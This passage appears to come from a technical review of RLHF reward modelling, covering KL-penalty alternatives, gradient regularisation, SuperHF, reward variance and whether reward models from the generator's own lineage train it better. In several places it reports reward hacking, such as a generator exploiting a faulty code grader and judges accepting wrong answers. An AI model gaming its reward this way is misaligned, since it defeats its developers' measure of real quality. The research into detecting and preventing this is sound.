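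Huang and colleagues apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on comparisons by using the implicit reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. Their version, χPO, replaces the log ratio in that reward with the ratio plus its logarithm. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
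|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods did about equally well at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen β or training for too long.

A harsh penalty on rare responses applies even when they are good, so a generator would incur a large penalty for discovering a good answer that the reference model almost never gives. The penalty also does little about flattery, length and other cues that the reward model scores too highly in ordinary text, as the last row of the comparison of the two divergences shows.

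### Adding a supervised loss

Another way to keep the generator near known text is to keep training it on examples while it learns from comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this method from a game between the generator and a pessimistic reward model. The generator is trained to score well, while the reward model must fit the comparisons but otherwise gives the generator the lowest scores it can. Where the comparisons don't settle a score, the reward model assigns a low one, so training no longer favors text that nobody has judged.

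The game is equivalent to minimising the DPO loss plus an ordinary supervised loss on responses that the data cover well, such as the ones people preferred. As in the earlier example from Rafailov and colleagues, the DPO loss alone can be just as low for a generator that writes responses nobody has judged as for one that writes the preferred responses. Adding the supervised loss favours the generator that writes the preferred responses.

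Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, their theoretical algorithm does nearly as well as any generator whose responses the data cover. Starting from two open models, they also report better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Huang and colleagues dispute that the guarantee applies to language models. It requires that the network can represent any blend of two generators it can represent, a condition that language models don't meet. They prove that without this condition, a generator trained on the combined loss can still overoptimise. The supervised loss may still be useful in practice, but it ties the generator to the quality of the examples, so it is least suitable when the aim is to write better answers than anyone has collected.

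### Measuring something other than distance from the reference model

The KL penalty discourages all changes in wording, even when the reward model can score the new wording accurately. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead applies the limit in the reward model's latent space, the compressed internal representation from which it computes its scores. The limit applies to the overall distribution of responses rather than to each token, and the paper presents it as leaving the generator more freedom than a KL penalty. This seems closer to the real concern, which is whether the responses still resemble the data the reward model was trained on. Its weakness is that it relies on the same reward model whose errors it is supposed to guard against. If the latent representation doesn't distinguish unreadable text from readable text, the limit won't stop the generator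 from producing unreadable text.

Some developers keep the KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current generator at intervals, so that the penalty measures only drift since the last replacement. This is called a reference reset. It makes the penalty a weak long-term limit because, under the formula for the penalised optimum, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Two stages that both reach their optimum at β = 1 therefore end in the same place as one stage at β = 0.5. In the earlier example with an ordinary answer, a good answer and a degenerate string, a single reset would raise the string's share from 0.09% to 42%.

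Yet Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets improved performance on Reddit summaries. They argue that reward hacking often happens at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the response changes its score a lot. True quality usually changes more smoothly, so a sharp peak is probably an error. According to their measurements, resets lead the generator to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. This explanation does not depend on the generator staying close to the original model.

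They then aim for flat regions directly, with a method called gradient regularisation. The generator maximises

average reward − γ × ‖gradient of the average reward‖²,

where the gradient measures how fast the reward changes with the generator's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, training computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once at slightly shifted ones, which adds to the cost.

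In one test, a model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics, with a larger language model judging its answers against the correct ones. Without gradient regularisation, the gradient grew sharply just as the judge began to accept wrong answers and the generator's true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented the collapse. It also outperformed a KL penalty when GPT compared summaries from models trained with RLHF.

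The theory behind the method assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also point out that the theory doesn't cover rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region. A reward model that scores every long answer slightly too high may well have no sharp peak to avoid.

### Filtering, and conditioning on a rating

Filtering and supervised training can replace the RL algorithm. In Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues' *SuperHF* (2023), the generator produces a batch of responses to each prompt, typically 16, and the reward model selects the best. The generator is then trained on it for one supervised step, and the process repeats. As in best-of-N, only the ranking matters, but repetition removes the protection that a fixed N gives. If every round copied the selected responses exactly, a response could become up to 16 times as likely per round, and could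 go from one in a billion to near certainty in eight rounds.

SuperHF therefore adds a forward KL term, which penalizes loss of variety. Without it, the generator reached the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer to many prompts, often an apology, an empty platitude or a claim to work in a large company's technical support team. With a weight of 0.35 on the KL term, the rewards were slightly lower and the answers stayed about as varied as the starting model's.

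Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF with PPO on models of 7 billion parameters. Across a range of settings, 85% of SuperHF runs increased the reward, against 15% of PPO runs. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF also reduced the mean squared error of the model's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions from 0.0081 to 0.0050, while PPO raised it to 0.0102. GPT-4 rated this SuperHF model highest of eight models overall, although its preferences were circular. SuperHF took about six times as long to train as PPO. The researchers needed months to get PPO working acceptably, so part of the difference may reflect how hard PPO is to tune rather than how well it works at its best.

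A related proposal is to condition the model on a rating. Developers put each text's rating in front of it and train the model to predict the whole sequence. To get a good answer, they then prompt the model with a rating that is high but that people regularly achieve, and let it continue. In the example where the degenerate string scored 8 and the good answer scored 2, asking for a 2 would return the good answer and exclude the string, whereas RL would keep training the model toward higher scores.

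Quantilisation, which Cohen and colleagues describe as closely related to KL regularisation, samples at random from the top share of the base model's responses, say the best 10%. No response can then become more than ten times as likely as it was under the base model, so the one-in-a-billion string would appear at most once in 100 million responses. The same limit keeps the average improvement modest.

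Supporters of conditioning expect it to keep more variety, because the model still learns to reproduce a distribution of text rather than to find one winning answer. Critics answer that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated samples, also seemed to lose variety. Too much fine-tuning of any kind might cause this loss. Critics add that real RL runs stop well short of the highest possible score, and that developers look at samples and notice when the model is tricking its raters.

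Conditioning also gives the model a harder task, which usually weakens results, because it has to learn what text looks like at every rating. It can also fail at extreme ratings. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, raising the minimum score for selecting responses ever higher eventually returns average quality to what it was without selection. The case for conditioning is therefore strongest for moderate ratings and for uses where several different answers are welcome.

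### Why many reasoning models train without a penalty

Since 2025, many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite those of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams. These models learn largely from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Unlike a learned reward model, such a program works equally well on any text, so the main reason for staying near the reference model no longer applies.

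The penalty also holds the generator back more in this setting, because the aim is to solve problems that the reference model rarely solves. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.2, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises the success rate to only 13%. Without a penalty, the best generator always solves the problem. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run a second model on every response. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved true quality no more than early stopping did, so developers may think they lose little by dropping it.

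A generator can still exploit a checker whose rules are faulty. The faulty grader in the coding experiment was also a program, and the generator exploited it in about half of its responses. Ackermann and colleagues observe a milder problem when part of the reward is for using the right format, because the generator can focus on the format and neglect the answer. A checker that grades only the final answer also doesn't reward the generator for keeping its reasoning readable.

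Many developers train the same model on both tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and open-ended tasks, where the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. Ackermann and colleagues warn that training without a KL penalty risks reward hacking on the open-ended tasks. A developer who drops the penalty for mathematics still needs some limit on the generator for open-ended tasks, or a reward model that stays accurate as the generator changes.

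## Does a generator learn better from a reward model built on its own model line?

A generator may learn better from a reward model built on a checkpoint from its own model line than from a stronger one built elsewhere. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a generator gained about 6 points with reward models from its own line, but only 1.5 points with reward models from a closely related line that scored higher on benchmarks. The experiment is small, though, and other studies suggest that a reward model's training data matters at least as much as its starting checkpoint.

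### The RewardBench 2 experiment

RewardBench 2 is mainly a test for reward models, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a high score on this test predicts good results in training. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, where most of them work. Each run used PPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and they reported the best checkpoint's average score on nine tests of ability. The generator scored 54.1 before PPO, and a version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same comparisons scored 60.3.

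Malik and colleagues trained each reward model on one or both of two collections. The Tulu collection has 270,000 comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, of responses from many models, including Tulu 3 8B SFT itself. The Skywork collection has 80,000 comparisons from existing public datasets. They also had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the untrained generator. They scored those picks on a different set of tests, so the last two columns below aren't comparable.

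| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Generator after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu checkpoint, Tulu comparisons (some with Skywork added) | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu checkpoint, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct checkpoint | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu checkpoint, Skywork comparisons only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

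The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat model, had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but the generators trained with them did poorly. The reward model with the top benchmark score, 72.9, produced a generator that scored 54.5, compared with 54.2 for a generator trained with a reversed-label reward model that did worse than guessing on the benchmark.

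Some of these reward models differ only in their starting checkpoint. When trained on the Tulu comparisons with identical settings, two reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and one built on Llama Instruct led to 56.4. When trained on both collections, the Tulu-based reward model led to 60.4, and two Llama-based ones led to 54.5 and 55.8. Switching from the Tulu checkpoint to a Llama one therefore lowered the score by 3 to 6 points, while repeating a recipe changed it by about 1 point. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reduced β to 0.0325.

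The two reward models trained only on Skywork comparisons also fell short, but by less. Malik and colleagues attribute this to training prompts that differed from those used in PPO. But the Tulu collection also contains the generator's own responses, so the Skywork training data may have been less closely tied to the generator in both prompts and responses.

### What differed between the two lines?

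Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, the first by the Allen Institute and the second by Meta. All 17 reward models therefore shared the generator's base model, so the gap must come from what happened after pretraining. Malik and colleagues left out reward models from other families because different tokenizers complicate PPO. They also didn't run PPO with a reward model built directly on the base model, which could have shown whether Tulu's fine-tuning helped or Meta's hurt.

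The reward model doesn't have to start from the same checkpoint as the generator. Two of the nine reward models that worked well started from a later Tulu checkpoint, which had already been through preference training and RL. The generators trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9.

Three mismatched reward models, all from one checkpoint, are weak evidence for a general rule. Their scores might just have had an unsuitable scale. The optimal generator depends on the reward divided by β, so halving the spread of the scores has the same effect as doubling β. Reducing β to 0.0325 would correct for scores up to 35% too narrow, but it would not help if the scores were much narrower than that or too wide.

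It's also not unusual for a more accurate reward model to train a worse generator, even when lineage plays no part. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes generators trained with successive checkpoints of a single 4-billion-parameter judge, a language model that gives written judgments. The most accurate checkpoint was not the best one to train with. RewardBench 2's stronger evidence for a lineage effect is its comparison of reward models that differ only in their starting checkpoint.

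This experiment measured average test scores, which are only loosely related to degenerate text. A score of 54.5 could come from a generator that hardly changed, or from one that improved at some tasks and broke down at others. Reporting only the best checkpoint of each run also hides any later collapse. The experiment shows that a reward model's lineage can affect how much a generator learns, but not that a shared lineage prevents unreadable output.

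### Drift or slow learning?

In the best-of-16 results, Llama-based reward models chose better among Tulu's responses than Tulu-based ones did, which rules out the explanation that Llama-based models can't judge Tulu's writing. However, best-of-16 stays within a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the unchanged generator, while PPO can take the generator much further.

This suggests that the Llama-based reward models were accurate near the starting point but lost accuracy faster as the generator drifted. Malik and colleagues did not test this inference, and it doesn't explain why Tulu-based reward models would stay more accurate on text that was new to both. Style may be the reason. Reward models slightly favour the responses of the model they started from, so a Llama-based one might pull the generator towards Llama's habits and away from Tulu's.

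There is a second explanation that involves no drift. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows why this matters. The paper defines reward variance, for a given prompt, as

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − average reward)²,

where both averages run over the generator's own responses. Suppose a generator gives a good answer half the time and a mediocre one otherwise. Scores of 1 and −1 give a variance of 1, and scores of 0.1 and −0.1 give a variance of 0.01, although both reward models rank the answers correctly.

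Multiplying all the scores by ten would remove that difference, so the paper's experiments first put every reward model's scores on a common scale. Even then, a reward model can use most of its range on text that the generator rarely writes. It might separate gibberish from readable answers by a wide margin but give all the readable answers nearly the same score. Such a model would protect well against gibberish, but the generator would learn little from it about writing better answers.

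If all the likely responses score close to the average, their advantages are close to zero and the RL updates almost vanish. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. The proof assumes exact updates and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

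Another theorem in the paper shows that no ranking of reward models can hold for every generator. Suppose A and B are both good responses. One reward model gives A a high score and every other response the same low score, and a second does the same for B. A generator that sometimes writes A but almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. A generator with the opposite tendencies learns faster from the second. The proof uses a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for each response.

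Neither theorem requires the reward model to come from the generator's model line, so a reward model from any family can train the generator well if it separates the responses the generator writes. In the paper's main experiment, training data alone made a large difference. The researchers built five reward models from the generator's own checkpoint, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Pythia-2.8B. They varied the share of prompts whose comparisons used the generator's own responses rather than responses by other models. A separate high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the comparisons and served as a proxy for true quality.

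| Share of prompts with the generator's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

All five reward models had the same lineage, but the reward variance fell by half across the table. The model in the last row was the most accurate of the five on other models' responses, which is what a typical benchmark measures. Generators trained with reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the generator's own learned poorly and tended to reward hack.

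The researchers also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.11. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM's original scores. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

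Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, though only a handful of reward models were tested. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and generators from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, the reward model that worked best differed between generators. One reward model had the highest variance for every generator, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for true reward to rise as much.

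Low reward variance would fit the RewardBench 2 results at least as well as drift does. After PPO with the Llama-based reward models, the generator scored only 0.4 to 2.3 points above its starting point, which is consistent with slow learning. A narrow spread of rewards would also leave best-of-16 unaffected. If drift was the cause, the generator should have earned high rewards at a large KL divergence, but if learning was slow, both should have stayed low. Measuring reward and KL divergence in the Llama-based runs would probably show which explanation is correct.

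Many developers now replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives every prompt's scores the same spread, so when the original scores vary little, it magnifies noise along with real differences in quality. Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 on two prompts. If real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt, noise makes up 8% of the total variance there. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the second, noise makes up 90%, yet after rescaling both prompts affect the generator equally strongly.

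A reward model that barely distinguishes the generator's responses still trains it poorly after GRPO rescales the rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. In an experiment with a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses.

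### Does shared knowledge help?

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of open models, gives an older argument for a shared lineage. Meta started its reward models from chat-model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the chat model. Its researchers worried that a mismatch could make the reward model favour hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. For example, if the chat model has learned when an obscure bridge opened but the reward model hasn't, the reward model can't distinguish the right date from an invented one and may reward any confident answer. The paper presents this as the reason for a design choice, not as an experimental result.

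In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue a related point, that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question beyond its knowledge, it falls back on whatever answer suited the unfamiliar questions in its training data. A reward model's answer is a score, so they trained reward models to judge answers to quiz questions and varied whether the unfamiliar examples were correct. Reward models whose unfamiliar examples were all correct answers later gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true, while those whose unfamiliar examples were all wrong answers gave low scores.

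The model that writes the training responses can cause the same problem if it has more knowledge than the reward model. Many of its obscure claims are true and earn high rewards, so the reward model, which can't check them, learns to give obscure claims high scores. If the responses instead come from the reward model's own pretrained model, most claims on obscure topics are false, and the reward model learns to give them lower scores.

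Kang and colleagues compared two reward models on biographies and on plot summaries of books and films. One learned from responses by Llama 2 7B, and the other from responses by GPT-3.5 to the same prompts. Each then trained a generator that started from Llama 2 7B. An automatic fact-checker gave each response 2 points per true fact and −3 per false one. Adding a claim with probability p of being true therefore changes the expected score by 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 60%. A reward model that overrates obscure claims removes the incentive to leave out doubtful ones.

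| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 53% | 54% |
| RL, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's responses | 64% | 80% |

The two RL generators wrote about the same number of true facts, but the better one wrote far fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of the obscure series *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog. The better RL generator wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

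This is good evidence that gaps in a reward model's knowledge can make a generator less truthful. But the two reward models differed in their training data, not their model line. For the argument to hold, the reward model must know most of what the model writing the training responses knows. When the generator writes those responses, a reward model from its own line automatically does. A more knowledgeable reward model from another line should too, though Kang and colleagues did not try one.

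A gap in knowledge also probably didn't cause the RewardBench 2 result, because language models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and Tulu and Llama Instruct had the same pretraining.

### Disagreement within one line

A reward model built from the same base model as the generator can still misjudge many of the generator's responses. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made ten generators and ten reward models from Llama 2 7B by varying the amount of training data, then tested every pairing on questions from Stack Exchange. Results improved with better generators and better reward models, but only up to a point.

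To find out why, the researchers had people compare two generators' answers to 1,000 questions, then checked whether the best reward model agreed. It disagreed on 35% of the pairs according to the paper's summary, and on about 40% according to the main text. Random choices would disagree on 50%. The same reward model had done well on answers from its usual datasets. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human judgements, and some pairs were probably close in quality, but the rate is still high for two networks with the same origin.

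Lu and colleagues then removed the questions that caused disagreement, and the trained generator improved. To avoid the need for human labels, they defined a measure of how badly a reward model suits a generator on a given question x:

mismatch = Σ π(y | x) × max(r(x, y) − r(x, good answer), 0),

where the sum runs over a set of bad answers y. An error in the reward model counts only if it puts a bad answer above a good one, and it counts for more if the generator is likely to write that answer.

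The bad answers came from three methods: GPT-4 wrote deliberately worse answers, a search found answers to similar but different questions, and an attack program altered good answers until they fooled the reward model. Dropping the worst 20% of questions according to the measure improved the results, while dropping a random 20% made no significant difference. The measure worked best with GPT-4's answers and worst with the attacked ones. The generator gave the tokens in GPT-4's answers an average probability of about 16%, compared with about 0.01% or less for those in the attacked answers. Plausible mistakes were therefore more useful for choosing training questions than text the generator would hardly ever write.

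This experiment found plenty of disagreement despite a shared starting point. It had no reward model from another family for comparison, so it can't show whether a shared starting point reduces disagreement.

### Reward models from other families

Later experiments don't show that a reward model from an unrelated family trains a generator very poorly, as the RewardBench 2 result would imply if it were a general rule. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with seven different reward models. The generator scored 23.7 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval before this training, 50.0 after training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, and 48.6 with a 7-billion-parameter one based on InternLM, an unrelated family. The two reward models also gave similar results on WildBench, at 20.8 and 19.9, but the InternLM-based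 one did better on Arena-Hard, by 45.3 to 39.8.

These two reward models also had different training data, which could hide a modest advantage for shared lineage. But the unrelated reward model clearly improved the generator a lot on chat benchmarks. RewardBench 2 measured mostly other abilities, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) used a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to train a generator from a different family, Qwen3-8B-Base, and varied the reward model's training data. The trained generator won 26.8% of its comparisons in the final evaluation when the reward model had learned from comparisons of the generator's own responses, and 22.4% when the reward model had learned from responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. A mixture of both gave a win rate of 30.7% but did not improve scores on a test of medical answers. The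 researchers suspect that the stronger model's responses mainly taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to an automatic judge.

Training data can also make reward models from different families resemble each other. *PoEM* (2026) tried to reproduce the scores of a large Llama-based reward model by combining the scores of others. Five smaller reward models, some built on Llama and some on Qwen but all trained on the same comparisons as the large one, explained 87% of the variation in its scores for responses to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. The results also hint at a family resemblance. When *PoEM* used generators trained with the five smaller reward models to predict the result of training with the large one, the prediction relied most on a Llama-based reward model, although a Qwen-based one scored slightly higher on RewardBench 2. Reward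 models that score responses similarly may not train generators equally well, but the similarity makes a large effect of lineage less likely when the training data is the same.

Lineage seems to matter even less when the reward comes from a capable general model that reads and grades the reasoning. *DRT* (2026) used four such judges to train models to reason about images and text, and the final average accuracy was between 66.7% and 67.5% with every judge. When judges from the GPT and Gemini families scored the same responses as a Qwen judge, their rewards correlated with the Qwen judge's at about 0.94 at three stages of training. Reasoning steps are easier to check than the quality of an open-ended answer, so this agreement may not extend to tasks where a reward model has to judge style or tone.

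A reward model from another family might even have an advantage. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards responses according to the probability a second language model assigns them. Using a second model from another family gave better results than rewarding the generator for its own confidence. The paper argues that a model from the generator's own family can only reinforce what the generator is already likely to produce. This comparison doesn't test that argument directly, because it didn't include a separate model from the same family.

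Requiring a reward model from the generator's own line can also mean accepting a weaker one. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that choosing a different base model could improve a reward model's performance by up to 14% compared with the most common choice. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a top reward model to a checkpoint from the generator's line, instead of using the finished reward model. Any loss of accuracy from doing this would have mattered little in their PPO runs, because Tulu-based reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 50 to 69 produced almost equally good results. For best-of-N, their results favour using the most accurate reward model available.

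## What does a reward model inherit from its base model, and when is a shared base a drawback?

A reward model inherits some of its base model's abilities and preferences in wording and style, and training on tens of thousands of human comparisons may not remove them. If the generator comes from the same base, the reward model can miss the errors the generator tends to make, and RL then preserves those errors or makes them more common. Researchers have measured this inheritance mostly by having reward models score fixed text, so its effect on a trained generator still largely has to be inferred.

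### Values from pretraining

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can give it a question and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. An earlier study did this with "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

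*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to study values. Its agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and its communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers gave each reward model 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared how the words ranked.

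The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did as answers to the positive questions, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, with a lot of overlap. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring answers for both families, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based ones.

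A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. These differences appeared whether the question was about the best thing or the worst thing, so part of the difference may be a preference for certain words regardless of the question, rather than something like a value.

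Size might also explain some of the differences among these ten, since three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based one had more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in similarly sized language models when they compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B themselves gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

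They then searched the whole shared vocabulary for the tokens on which the two language models differ most. The log ratio of the two probabilities, the quantity behind implicit rewards, is a poor guide here because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. They weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½ × (p + q) × log(q / p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Suppose Gemma gives a word 1% and Llama gives it 50%. The log ratio is 3.9 and the weighted score is about 1.0. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but a weighted score of almost zero. "Freedom" had the highest weighted score of all, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion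 parameters, and the gap tended to grow with size.

### How much preference data weakens the effect?

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training.

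Training on a second collection used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduced the gap, but removing most of it took about 100,000. The source of the comparisons mattered little. However, a reward model built on a third base, Qwen2.5-3B, leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and even the largest dataset did not close its gap from the other two.

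The gap was also large in a pair of public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used the method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which keeps the base model's output layer in training. Christian and colleagues suggest that because this method preserves what the base model learned, it could well preserve the base model's leanings too, but they say that this needs a more targeted experiment.

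The evidence is mixed on whether a reward model also inherits the base model's tendency to assign nonsense a low probability. At the end of training, the lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing were mostly obscure characters and scraps of computer code. But the top answers of the Qwen-based reward model included "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of "merchantability", which is common in software licences. It was not among the top five in the first saved copy of the model, so training on human preferences apparently moved it up.

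These tests used one-word answers, and a leaning that is clear in a single word might matter little in a page of text, although the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. Christian and colleagues trained no generators, so they did not measure how much the leanings affect a generator's writing. A KL penalty would not correct the leanings if the generator came from the same base as the reward model, because the reference model would share them.

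### Abilities and style

A reward model can benefit from what it inherits from its base model. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different language models on the same comparisons. One built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model known for mathematics, scored 71.6% on the mathematics questions, while one built on a Llama model ten times its size scored 69.9%.

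Ahrabian and colleagues compared a wider range of base models. In December 2024, half of the 30 highest-ranked reward models on the original RewardBench were built on Llama 3 models. To test whether Llama 3 was a good default, they trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, all on the same small public dataset, and tuned the learning rate for each. They compared each reward model with one built on a Llama 3 model of similar size. The best alternatives scored 3% to 14% higher in relative terms, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat Llama.

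The dataset was small, so these gains may overstate how much the base model matters to a developer with much more data. Ahrabian and colleagues say that larger datasets might change how some models behave. They measured only benchmark accuracy and did not train any generators.

Fine-tuning between pretraining and reward modelling also matters. Both groups built reward models from several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B but used different benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

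| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench, Ahrabian and colleagues | RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO and RL | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

In both studies the plain base model was the worst starting point. The later stages, preference training and RL, lowered the score in the first study but made almost no difference in the second. The second study used far more comparisons, which may have made up for any damage from those stages.

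A reward model also favours text written by the model it started from. Malik and colleagues tested this with 977 prompts and responses from eight language models. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers converted each one's scores into ranks within each prompt and averaged the ranks. They then compared reward models with one another, because all of them would rank Llama's responses highly if those responses were simply the best. Llama-based reward models show favouritism only if they rank Llama's responses higher than other reward models do.

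They found such an advantage for Tulu-, Llama- and Qwen-based reward models. They call it slight but statistically significant, and report it in a chart of average ranks rather than as a single figure. Training data also affected the rankings, with reward models trained on the Tulu comparisons ranking Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork did. But the advantage for the base model's text remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

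### Shared blind spots

The main argument against a shared base is that the reward model may fail to penalize the generator's most typical mistakes. Suppose a generator answers some type of question correctly 65% of the time, makes a habitual mistake 30% of the time and makes a rare mistake 5% of the time. A reward model from the same base shares the error behind the habitual mistake, so it gives that mistake full reward and penalizes only the rare one. Under a weak KL penalty, the optimal generator drops the rare mistake and keeps the other answers in their old proportions. It is then right about 68% of the time and makes the habitual mistake about 32% of the time, up from 30%.

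An unrelated reward model might catch the frequent mistake but miss the rare one. The best generator would then be right 93% of the time.

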